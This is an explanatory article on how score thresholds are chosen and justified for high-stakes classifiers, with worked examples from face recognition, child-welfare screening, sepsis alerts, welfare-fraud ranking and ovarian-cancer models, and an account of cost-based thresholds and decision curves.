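# Thresholds and borderline cases in high-stakes AI classification

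## How does a classifier turn a score into a decision?

An AI classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, usually after being trained on past examples. Hospitals use classifiers to pick out patients who may have cancer, and police forces use them to look for wanted people in a crowd. Welfare agencies, lenders and schools use them too. Most classifiers give each case a numerical score, such as an estimated probability or a measure of how alike two faces are, rather than a plain yes or no. The case then counts as positive if its score is at or above a chosen threshold, or cut-off, and negative otherwise.

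### From input to action

Face recognition follows an unusually clear sequence of steps, which the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes. The software finds a face in an image and converts it into a set of numbers called a template. It then compares two templates and outputs a similarity score, often on a scale from 0 to 1. No two photographs of a face are identical, because the lighting, expression, head angle and camera noise vary, so somebody has to decide how high a score is high enough. Some British police systems that scan passers-by use a threshold of 0.6, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology. The software disregards lower scores. If the score is 0.6 or higher, it alerts officers near the camera, who decide what to do. The input is a photograph, the label is "possible match", and the action is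 whatever the officers do next.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the label is linked more directly to a decision. Staff there use a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool's developers began with nearly 77,000 past referrals and 800 items of administrative data. The model estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years and reports it as a score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), if the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the call screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software sets the default decision to "investigate". If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to dismiss the report. Supervisors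 regularly override both defaults.

Allegheny County's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the model as supporting professional judgment, not replacing it. That is true of the formal decision, but a family with a young child starts from a presumption of investigation at a score of 18 and not at 17.

A decision is high-stakes because of the action that follows from it, and the mathematics can be the same as for a low-stakes one. Greg Fiumara, a fingerprint researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares two such cases in NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*. If a phone fails to recognise its owner's finger, the owner loses a few seconds typing, whereas a wrong match to a crime-scene print could link an innocent person to a crime. US federal policy has a more formal test, which Kupor (2026), the director of the government's personnel office, sets out for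 agencies in the memorandum *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. A use of AI is "high-impact" when a decision is based mainly on the AI's output and has serious consequences for, among other things, someone's rights, health, safety, or access to education, credit, housing, work or public services. On Kupor's reading, a use can still be high-impact when an official signs off on the decision, depending on whether the official's own review or the AI's output in fact supplied the justification.

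### Two ways to be wrong

Here, "the condition" means whatever the classifier is meant to detect, such as a tumour, a wanted person or a loan that will go unpaid. Four outcomes are possible. A true positive is a flagged case that has the condition, and a false positive is a flagged case that does not. A false negative, or miss, is an unflagged case that has the condition, and a true negative is an unflagged case that does not.

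Four rates describe how a classifier performs on a group of people:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition before any test.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.

People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is what a flagged person wants to know.

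Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a condition, and its operators are considering two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| True positives | 90 | 70 |
| False negatives | 10 | 30 |
| False positives | 495 | 99 |
| True negatives | 9,405 | 9,801 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% (90 of 585) | 41% (70 of 169) |

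At the lower threshold, the classifier flags 90% of the people who have the condition and 5% of those who don't, but about 85% of its flags are wrong because the condition is rare. Only 100 of the 10,000 people screened have it, so the classifier produces 90 true positives and 495 false ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 had the condition, the same classifier at the same threshold would produce 900 true positives and 450 false ones, and two-thirds of its flags would be right.

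POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition in 2024–25 were true, which gives a positive predictive value of 99.5%. It also reports a false positive rate of 0.0003%. This is evidently the same ten false alerts divided by the number of faces the cameras scanned, which would be over three million. Neither figure measures how many wanted people walked past without an alert, so the sensitivity remains unknown.

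In the table, raising the threshold spares 396 people a false flag but misses 20 more people who have the condition. These 416 people are the ones whose scores lie between the two thresholds, and about one in 21 of them has the condition. Everyone else gets the same label either way. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how to label these 416 people, and that depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the table doesn't show.

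No threshold eliminates both false positives and misses, because the scores of people with and without the condition overlap. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both at once, the operators need a classifier that separates the two groups' scores more clearly. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would miss 10 people and wrongly flag 99. The classifier in the table can reach either of those rates, but not both at the same threshold.

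### The ROC curve

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) show the same trade-off in real patients. They applied a series of thresholds to an ovarian tumour model's predictions for a group in which 41% of the tumours were malignant. With the threshold at a predicted risk of 6%, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 61%. At 50%, sensitivity fell to 76% and specificity rose to 90%. At 0.1%, the model flagged practically everyone, so it missed no cancers, and its positive predictive value equalled the base rate of 41%. Wynants and colleagues conclude that a model has no single sensitivity, which is why a figure quoted without its threshold means very little.

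The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-offs available with a classifier by plotting its sensitivity (vertical axis) against its false positive rate (horizontal axis) at every possible threshold. The false positive rate is 100% minus the specificity. Two points on the invented classifier's curve are 90% sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate and 70% sensitivity at 1%. Random scores would give a straight diagonal line, and the better the classifier, the closer its curve bends towards the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the curve as a single number, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

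The curve helps distinguish a bad classifier from a badly placed threshold. In an earlier study, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave written patient descriptions to ChatGPT Health, a consumer service built on a language model. The service sent only 48% of the emergencies to an emergency department and wrongly sent about 10% of the other cases there. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused 576 of these descriptions, 64 of them emergencies. They asked several language models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. Models from other families caught 94–100% of the emergencies, with false positive rates of 12–28%. But all the models, including GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, ranked the patients well, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99.

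Much of the service's failure therefore looks like a threshold in the wrong place. When Yamin and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. But the threshold doesn't explain the whole failure, because the service's result lay below GPT-5-mini's curve. Some threshold on that model's own probabilities would have caught more emergencies for the same number of false alarms. The team also could not rerun the service, whose exact configuration is not public. Still, it seems clear that a system can have a threshold that nobody wrote down. A language model that answers "go to the emergency department" or "see a doctor tomorrow" is applying a threshold, and in these tests that threshold varied from model to model.

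### What the number means

An ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. If an engineer halved every score, the curve would not change, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag far fewer people. A good curve is therefore no evidence that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of the predicted outcome.

This requires the score to be calibrated. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition: among all the cases to which a calibrated classifier gives 0.8, about 80% are positive. In symbols, P(condition | score = s) = s for every value of s. Modern classifiers are often poorly calibrated. The usual fix is to compare scores with actual outcomes on cases not used in training, then fit a function that corrects the scores. Across nearly 2,000 experiments, Berta and colleagues found that smooth correction functions did better than methods that sort scores into bins.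 Yamin and colleagues found that most of the triage models gave poorly calibrated probabilities despite their excellent ranking.

A similarity score is not a probability, so a face-matching score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two pictures show the same person. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) notes that, for one type of forensic score, only the rank order has meaning, and two scores close in value can represent evidence of very different strength. Forensic laboratories therefore convert scores into likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the observed score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person than if they show different people.

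The conversion needs calibration too, and one calibration may not suit everyone. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight face recognisers on images of 4,991 computer-generated people from 18 ancestry groups. On passport photos, the groups hardly differed. On simulated security-camera images, a single calibration overstated the strength of the evidence for South Asian faces, among others, and understated it for European ones, with about a fivefold gap between the extremes. The bias ran in the same direction in two collections of real faces, though it was much smaller in one.

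The probability that a match is right depends on the base rate as well as the likelihood ratio, so even a sound ratio doesn't give that probability by itself. Suppose a suspect is one of 10,000 people who, before the comparison, are equally likely to be the person on the camera. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 then raises the probability that the suspect is that person from 0.01% to about 9%.

Ranks are another kind of score that people easily misread. COMPAS, a tool that US criminal justice agencies use to assess offenders, reports risk in deciles from 1 to 10. According to the vendor's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a decile gives a person's place within a comparison group of other offenders. An 8 puts someone above roughly 70% of that group, but it does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. If the group consisted mainly of low-risk people, even a high decile could correspond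 to a low risk. Deciles also cover unequal ranges of the raw score. On the scale for general reoffending, the three deciles that the guide labels "medium" together span about 0.6 points, while the lowest decile alone spans about 1.5. Because scores are crowded together in the middle, a small difference there can move a person into another category.

### Either side of the line

Even when a classifier's scores are well-calibrated probabilities, any threshold separates people with nearly the same risk. If the threshold is 0.5, about 49 of every 100 people who score 0.49 have the condition, as do about 51 of every 100 who score 0.51, but the classifier flags only the second group. It also gives a person at 0.51 the same label as a person at 0.99. The same problem arises at other thresholds. The 0.5 value is only a convention, as *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain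 Event* (2025) points out, and the paper cites a US cancer guideline that sets the threshold between yearly surveillance and preventive treatment at a predicted probability of 0.017. Good calibration also doesn't identify individual mistakes. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) notes that knowing 70% of the predictions made with confidence 0.7 are correct doesn't show which predictions are the wrong 30%.

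The difference between a score of 0.49 and one of 0.51 may also have nothing to do with the people being classified. In face recognition, different lighting or a turn of the head can shift the score, and how often such shifts change a label has to be measured. A borderline case is one whose score is close enough to the threshold that a small, irrelevant change like these could alter its label. Two people with nearly identical scores can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so that one is called back for a biopsy and the other is sent home.

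## How are the thresholds now in use chosen?

People often object that a threshold is arbitrary, which can mean three different things. Nobody may have given a reason for it. The reason given may be unrelated to the harm that false positives and misses do, such as that it was the software's default setting. Or a line may have had to go somewhere, and any point within some range would have served. A speed limit of 50 km/h is arbitrary in this last sense, since 49 or 51 would work as well.

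The choice of a threshold is flawed if it has no reason behind it or an irrelevant one. Picking one point from a range of equally good ones is not a flaw, but whoever picks it should be able to show that the range is sensible. Complaints about these are easy to confuse. "We needed a line" is a fair answer to someone who objects to having any threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is 80 and not 99.

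### Software defaults

Many machine-learning libraries label a case positive when its estimated probability is above 0.5, unless the programmer specifies another value. A threshold of 0.5 does the least harm on average if the probabilities are well calibrated and a false positive is exactly as bad as a miss, because every case above it is more likely than not to be positive.

Often neither assumption holds. In the ovarian tumour data described earlier, Wynants and colleagues found the fewest errors at a threshold of 31%. Their figures imply that about six in ten of the patients with a predicted risk between 31% and 50% had cancer. The model's predictions were too low for these patients, and the default threshold of 50% would have labelled them all negative.

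The best-known dispute over a default threshold concerns Rekognition, Amazon's cloud service for analysing images. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, used it to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The ACLU kept the default threshold of 80%, and the service wrongly matched 28 members to people in the arrest photos. Amazon replied that 80% suits many general uses but not public safety, for which it recommended 99% (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, 2018). A spokesperson said 80% was acceptable for photos of hot dogs, chairs and animals (Route Fifty, *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*, 2018).

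Amazon's advice to police about thresholds was inconsistent. The watchdog group POGO found an earlier Amazon post that used 85% in an example about identifying persons of interest. After the ACLU's test, Amazon first recommended 95% and then, a day later, 99%, BuzzFeed News reported. It seems unlikely that new test results prompted the change so quickly.

Amazon therefore set the default for general use and left it to customers to change it. AWS, its cloud division, tells customers that the threshold directly affects how many people the service misidentifies, and that they should choose one to suit their needs. Customers can reasonably do this if they know the error rates on photos like their own, but Amazon disclosed little about what the score meant, except that higher was better. A police force could hardly work out what it would gain by raising the threshold from 80% to 99%. The Washington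 County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, the only police user known at the time, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. Presumably its officers decided case by case which of the suggested faces to pursue.

The 80% default was based on general image searches rather than on the harm of sending police after the wrong person. The 99% figure was meant to address that harm, but Amazon did not publicly explain why 99% was better than 98% or 97%.

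### Vendor settings

Hospitals face a similar problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells electronic health record software to many US hospitals. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches the hospital's threshold. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability.

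The first version of the Epic sepsis model, released in 2018, performed badly in outside tests. A 2021 study by Wong and others found an AUC of only 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026). At standard alert thresholds, the model's sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value 12%, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). A different threshold could not have fixed this, because with such a low AUC, any large gain in sensitivity would have brought many more false alerts.

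Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patient records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures from Epic in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and it did better than the original at all four, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92.

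However, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases differed between sites: 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught well under 60%. The local adjustments and differences between the patients may each explain part of the variation.

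Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a hospital's initial evaluation of the second version of its sepsis model, after which each health system chooses its own, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested the unadjusted model at 25 on nearly 32,000 stays in a three-hospital network around Boston, without showing the alerts to staff. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and produced about six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers judged each prediction separately by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the ratio rose to about 24 to one.

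The threshold of 25 also worked very differently by age. Among patients under 34, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of stays without sepsis. Among those over 69, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged about 32%. A hospital that looked only at the overall figures would not see that most of its false alerts came from older patients.

It seems defensible for a vendor to suggest a provisional threshold and advise hospitals to test it locally, but hospitals may not do the testing. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally, and in those hospitals a provisional threshold can easily become permanent. A local test can show a hospital how many alerts and misses to expect at 25 or 35, but the staff must still decide how many false alerts to accept for each earlier diagnosis. Even the 60% sensitivity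 in the four-site study was a benchmark the researchers chose for comparing sites, and a hospital that adopted it would miss four cases in ten.

### Staff capacity

Some agencies decide how many cases to investigate, rank everyone by score and work down from the top until they reach that number. The threshold is then whatever score the last person they investigate has.

Rotterdam used this method to look for welfare fraud. From 2017 the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model it built with the consulting firm Accenture. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments, and officials singled out the top 10%. Rotterdam reports in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms that it decided each year how many people to invite to an investigation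 interview, then invited those with the highest scores, apart from some exceptions such as people it had recently investigated.

A quota makes one person's label depend on everyone else's score. Rotterdam's quota of ten per cent of 30,000 welfare recipients put 3,000 people on the list. If the city had cut the quota to 2,000, a thousand of them would have dropped off without any change in their behaviour or scores. Someone just below the line could have moved onto the list because people with higher scores had left the welfare system. Rotterdam also rebuilt the model every year, so recipients could not safely compare their scores from one year to the next.

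A quota based on how many interviews staff can conduct has a sound reason, and taking the highest scores first is a sensible way to ration their time. But capacity only sets a maximum. An agency with time for 3,000 interviews still needs a separate reason to interview the 3,000th person, whose risk may be too low to justify the intrusion. An agency with too few investigators may also leave out people it has strong grounds to investigate. In both cases, whether someone is labelled "high risk" depends partly on the agency's budget.

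Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 and has not used it since the beginning of 2022. The municipality looked into building an improved version and concluded that this was not currently possible.

### Score bands and default decisions

The designers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool considered harm when they set its main threshold. County leaders cared most about children who die or nearly die from abuse or neglect, so in the first version the designers set the threshold for a default investigation to capture as many of these children as possible. About a quarter of all referrals scored above it, including 60 of the 123 referrals linked to a death or near-death.

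This is a relevant reason, but the evidence was thin. The designers regarded an incident as preventable in any sense only if it happened more than 50 days after the call, which was true of only 18 of the linked referrals. The aim also can't determine a threshold by itself, because a lower threshold always captures at least as many children. To stop at a quarter of referrals rather than half, the designers must have made some judgment about how many families the county should investigate.

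The county has since changed some of its thresholds. In 2019, according to Allegheny County's methodology report, the software recommended dismissing a report if every score was below 11 and every child was at least 12 years old. By 2024 the county had raised the score limit to 12 and lowered the age limit to seven. For a family with children aged eight and eleven and a highest score of 12, the call screener would have seen the score but no recommendation in 2019, while in 2024 the default would have been to dismiss the report. The high-risk threshold was 18 in both years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says its leadership made the policy changes, with input from frontline staff and its own data analysis.

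What a threshold of 18 means also depends on how the software assigns scores. Gerchick and colleagues (2023) examined this in the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, using the county's data and model weights. The designers had sorted the predicted probabilities into 20 equal groups, so each score covered about 5% of the children in the test data. A score of 20 therefore means that a child's estimated risk is in the top 5%. Fewer than half of the children with that score are later removed from home.

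The software then labels the whole household by its highest-scoring child. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, three children have scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the child with a score of 5, but the family receives the high-risk label. Scores of 18 to 20 cover about 15% of individual children by design, yet according to the county's 2019 report, 24% of referrals were in the high-risk group. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households in the data would have received the label, compared with 20% of other households.

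Small choices about a model's inputs can also push a family's score over the threshold. The auditors found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of using public behavioural health services. Scores were up to three points higher when there was such a record, enough to raise a 15 to an 18. These choices can change who is labelled high-risk while barely changing overall accuracy. When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation records, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with such records who were labelled high-risk fell by over 10%.

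The audit also quotes the tool's designers, who called one of their thresholds "rather arbitrary" and said they had found it by trial and error. That threshold was the rule for deciding which variables the model would use, not the score of 18, though critics could easily confuse the two. The rule could still affect who reached 18, since it helped determine whether, for example, a family's mental health history counted.

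The county has a partial reply on race. Its 2024 review cites a study in which the gap between Black and White children's investigation rates, among the highest-risk referrals, fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool was introduced. This is compatible with the audit's figures, because those describe differences in labels rather than investigations, and screeners already investigated Black children more often before they had scores. The study does not show that 18 is the right threshold or that a household should take the score of its highest-scoring child.

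Allegheny County has disclosed far more than most users of such tools, including its bands, its age rules, the share of referrals in each band and how the model was built. It is less clear whether affected families had any say in where the thresholds were set. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a critical reading of the county's documents, lists the people named as stakeholders in an official evaluation: agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. One topic at the community meetings was whether the tool would collect new data about families, and the presenters explained that it would not.

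### The best threshold for one dataset

Researchers often let the data choose. They try every threshold on a set of cases with known outcomes and keep the one that scores best on some statistical measure. A common measure is the Youden index:

Youden index = sensitivity + specificity − 100%

It runs from 0 for guessing to 100% for perfect classification. Another measure is the total number of errors.

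These measures can favour different thresholds. The previous section's invented classifier screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a condition. The Youden index favours the lower threshold, where it is 85% (90% + 95% − 100%), over the higher one, where it is 69% (70% + 99% − 100%). But the lower threshold produces 505 errors and the higher one 129. Flagging nobody would produce only 100 errors, so the error count favours that over either threshold.

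Each measure implicitly weighs the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. A count of errors treats the two as equally bad. The Youden index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and one of specificity. If 100 people have the condition and 9,900 don't, a point of sensitivity is one person and a point of specificity is 99 people, so the index treats one miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms. Either judgment might be right for a particular disease, but a researcher who reports "the optimal threshold" has usually made one of them without discussing the disease.

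The results of Wynants and colleagues show that statistics may be of little help in choosing a threshold. The table converts their rounded rates into numbers of patients for a group of 1,000, of whom 410 have cancer.

| Threshold | Missed cancers | False positives | Total errors | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | 59% |
| 20% | 29 | 118 | 147 | 73% |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 | 73% |
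| 41% | 70 | 71 | 141 | 71% |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 | 66% |

As the threshold rises from 20% to 41%, the total number of errors and the Youden index barely change, but the number of missed cancers more than doubles. These two measures therefore give little reason to prefer either end of the range, although a patient would have a strong reason. The 6% threshold, which Wynants and colleagues derived from estimates of harm, produces by far the most errors in the table. The next section explains their approach.

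A flat peak also makes the "best" threshold unstable. Suppose two thresholds have the same true Youden index of 50%. The lower one has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%, and the higher one has 70% and 80%. A team tests them on 20 people with the condition and 20 without. On average, two people from each group will have scores between the thresholds, but the numbers vary by chance. If four people with the condition and one person without it have scores in that range, the lower threshold's measured Youden index will be 15 points higher. Another sample could just as easily favour the higher threshold.

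In about four samples out of five, one of these two equally good thresholds looks better than the other, and in about two out of five the gap is at least ten points. If the team always reports the better-looking one, its reported Youden index will average about 54%, although the true value is 50%. With 200 people in each group, the average falls to about 51%. Real studies often compare many thresholds, which makes it more likely that one will look impressive by chance.

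When a team chooses a threshold and measures its accuracy on the same sample, both the choice and the measurement partly reflect chance features of that sample. In a new sample, the best threshold will probably be different and the old one will probably be less accurate. Wynants and colleagues warn of both effects, especially in small datasets. Testing the threshold on a separate set of cases avoids the inflated accuracy, but the threshold may still be poor if the set used to choose it was small. This is one reason to report results at several thresholds.

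Selective reporting can spread the problem through a whole literature. Suppose ten teams test the same depression questionnaire, and each publishes results only for the threshold that did best in its own sample. A reviewer who wants to know how well a threshold of 10 points works will find figures only from the teams for which 10 did well. The figures for 11 points will come from different teams and patients. When the reviewer averages the figures at each threshold, sensitivity may appear to rise as the threshold rises, which cannot happen within one group of patients. The remedy is for every team to publish its results at every threshold, or to share its data so that the reviewer can calculate them.

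### The case for a conventional threshold

Despite these problems, a fixed threshold has advantages over one that each hospital or agency works out for itself and revises whenever new data arrive. A fixed threshold is predictable, so staff can plan for it and outsiders can check whether the agency followed it. It can also reduce differences between decision-makers. Before Allegheny County had its tool, screeners decided similar cases inconsistently. They investigated almost half of the reports that the model later ranked as lowest-risk and dismissed a quarter of those it ranked as highest-risk.

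A fixed threshold also makes favouritism harder. An official who can choose the threshold after seeing the names can spare a friend or pursue an enemy and defend the choice as professional judgment. Under Allegheny's 2019 rules, a supervisor could decline to investigate a high-risk report but had to justify the decision in writing, which left a record for others to examine. Fixed thresholds can also save time. Wynants and colleagues generally prefer continuous risks to categories, but they accept that risk groups linked to recommended actions are useful in emergency medicine, where there may be no time to discuss what a risk of 18% means for a particular patient.

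The benefit of a shared threshold for comparing sites is more complicated. The four-site study suggests that if every hospital used a sepsis threshold of 25, the share of cases caught would vary widely. Hospitals would need different thresholds to all reach 60% sensitivity. A profession that wants a shared standard must therefore choose between a common threshold and a common sensitivity.

Conventions can also conflict or go out of date. In 2013, US heart associations lowered the risk threshold at which they recommended treatment to prevent cardiovascular disease, and a federal advisory panel later set a higher one. In 2019, Wynants and colleagues cited detailed analyses of benefits and harms that suggested the threshold was still too low. Either guideline gave doctors a predictable rule, but patients whose risk fell between the two thresholds could receive different advice depending on which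 guideline their doctor used. Predictability is a reason to fix a threshold and announce any change in advance, but it doesn't justify a particular number, since a threshold of 17 or 19 in Allegheny County would be as predictable as one of 18.

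## What would justify one threshold over another?

The most direct reason to prefer one threshold to another is that it does less harm. Decision theory gives a formula for the least harmful threshold. The formula requires a calibrated probability for each case and an estimate of how bad each outcome would be.

### The cost-based threshold

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to operate on a patient who has cancer with probability p. Let C_TP be the harm, financial or otherwise, from a true positive, C_FP from a false positive, C_FN from a false negative and C_TN from a true negative.

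The expected harm of operating is p × C_TP + (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected harm of not operating is p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_TN. If leaving a healthy person alone does no harm, C_TN is zero, and operating is at least as good as not operating when

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × (C_FN − C_TP)

The difference C_FN − C_TP is the harm that the doctor avoids by catching a true case. Call it B_TP, the benefit of a true positive. Solving for p gives the threshold t:

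t = C_FP / (C_FP + B_TP)

If a false positive does as much harm as catching a case prevents, the threshold is 50%. If catching a case prevents nine times as much harm, the threshold is 10%. The base rate doesn't change the threshold, because a calibrated probability already takes it into account.

Wynants and colleagues apply the formula to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model from the earlier sections. It uses nine facts about the patient, including her age, a blood marker and several features of the ultrasound scan. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. They estimate 95% for a missed cancer, because the diagnosis comes late and a general surgeon may operate instead of a cancer specialist. The estimate is 15% for a cancer that doctors catch. It is 5% for a false positive, which is the risk of complications such as a blood clot or a bowel obstruction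 when surgeons remove a benign tumour. A true negative is counted as harmless, since ultrasound is very safe.

B_TP is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. For a patient with a 10% risk, the expected harm is 6 units with surgery and 9.5 without it. For a patient with a 3% risk, it is 5.3 with surgery and 2.9 without it.

The next table applies these costs to 1,000 patients, 410 of whom have cancer, using the sensitivities and specificities that Wynants and colleagues report. It counts 80 units for each missed cancer and 5 for each false positive, and leaves out the 15 units that every cancer patient incurs whether or not doctors catch the disease.

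| Threshold | Missed cancers × 80 | False positives × 5 | Avoidable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 0 | 590 × 5 = 2,950 | 2,950 |
| 6% (harm-based) | 8.2 × 80 = 656 | 230.1 × 5 = 1,151 | 1,807 |
| 10% | 12.3 × 80 = 984 | 177 × 5 = 885 | 1,869 |
| 20% | 28.7 × 80 = 2,296 | 118 × 5 = 590 | 2,886 |
| 31% (fewest errors) | 49.2 × 80 = 3,936 | 88.5 × 5 = 443 | 4,379 |
| 41% (base rate) | 69.7 × 80 = 5,576 | 70.8 × 5 = 354 | 5,930 |
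| 50% (software default) | 98.4 × 80 = 7,872 | 59 × 5 = 295 | 8,167 |

A hundred units correspond to one patient who dies or becomes severely ill, so avoidable harm affects about 18 patients in 1,000 at a threshold of 6%, 44 at 31% and 82 at 50%. On these estimates, a hospital that used ADNEX with any of the last three thresholds would do more harm than one that ignored the model and operated on everyone.

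The difference between 6% and 10% is too small to matter, given the uncertainty in the rates. The harm estimates are also crude, because they treat a death and a serious blood clot as equally bad. A missed cancer is presumably more likely to kill than an unnecessary operation, so giving more weight to deaths would lower the threshold further.

The benefit of catching a case also depends on how well the intervention works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only at a heart attack risk of 10% or more, because at 10% it prevents a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it, which matches the side effect rate. If the drug prevented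 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. An agency that can't say how much its intervention helps the people it correctly flags therefore has no basis for a low threshold.

### Net benefit and decision curves

People may agree that a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary operation and still disagree about how much worse. Net benefit allows researchers to test a classifier under each view. For n cases and a threshold t,

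net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The weight t / (1 − t) equals C_FP / B_TP, so at a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts as one-ninth of a true positive. Vickers and colleagues compare this weight to the exchange rate a wine importer needs to work out the profit when buying in euros and selling in dollars.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, calculate the net benefit of using ADNEX to choose between advanced and conservative surgery in a later group of 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the model produced 414 true positives and 164 false positives. Its net benefit was (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44, which is equivalent to finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no false positives.

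Advanced surgery for everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The model's advantage over that policy looks larger when counted in operations. The model spared 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery but missed 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the misses offset 180 of the 296, leaving a net 116 operations avoided, or 13 per 100 women.

A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, alongside the results of intervening on everyone and on no one. Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with an invented study of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. One in ten of these men has an aggressive tumour, and a second test could show who needs a biopsy. That test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, so among 1,000 men it gives 40 true positives and 90 false positives. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 men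 at three thresholds.

| Threshold | False positives that cancel out one true positive | Use the second test | Biopsy everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 35 | 53 |
| 10% | 9 | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 18 | −125 |

Giving no one a biopsy always has a net benefit of zero. A man who would accept 19 unnecessary biopsies to find one aggressive cancer should skip the second test and have the biopsy, while a man who would accept only nine should take the test first. The study's statistical model has a higher net benefit than the test or either default at every threshold from about 3% to 20%, and thresholds above 20% are judged unreasonable for this disease in the study. Doctors who disagree about the threshold within that range can therefore still agree to use the model.

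The range of thresholds should come from the decision they will be used for, and researchers should fix it before they see the results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* specified in advance a range of 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert or for more tests. At 5%, a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30% it counts about 2.3 times as much.

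For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. The model did better than both defaults across that range. A clinician at 5% would accept 19 false positives for each cancer found, while one at 40% would accept only 1.5. In the data of Wynants and colleagues, about 22% of patients had a predicted risk between 6% and 41%, so their treatment could depend on which clinician's values apply.

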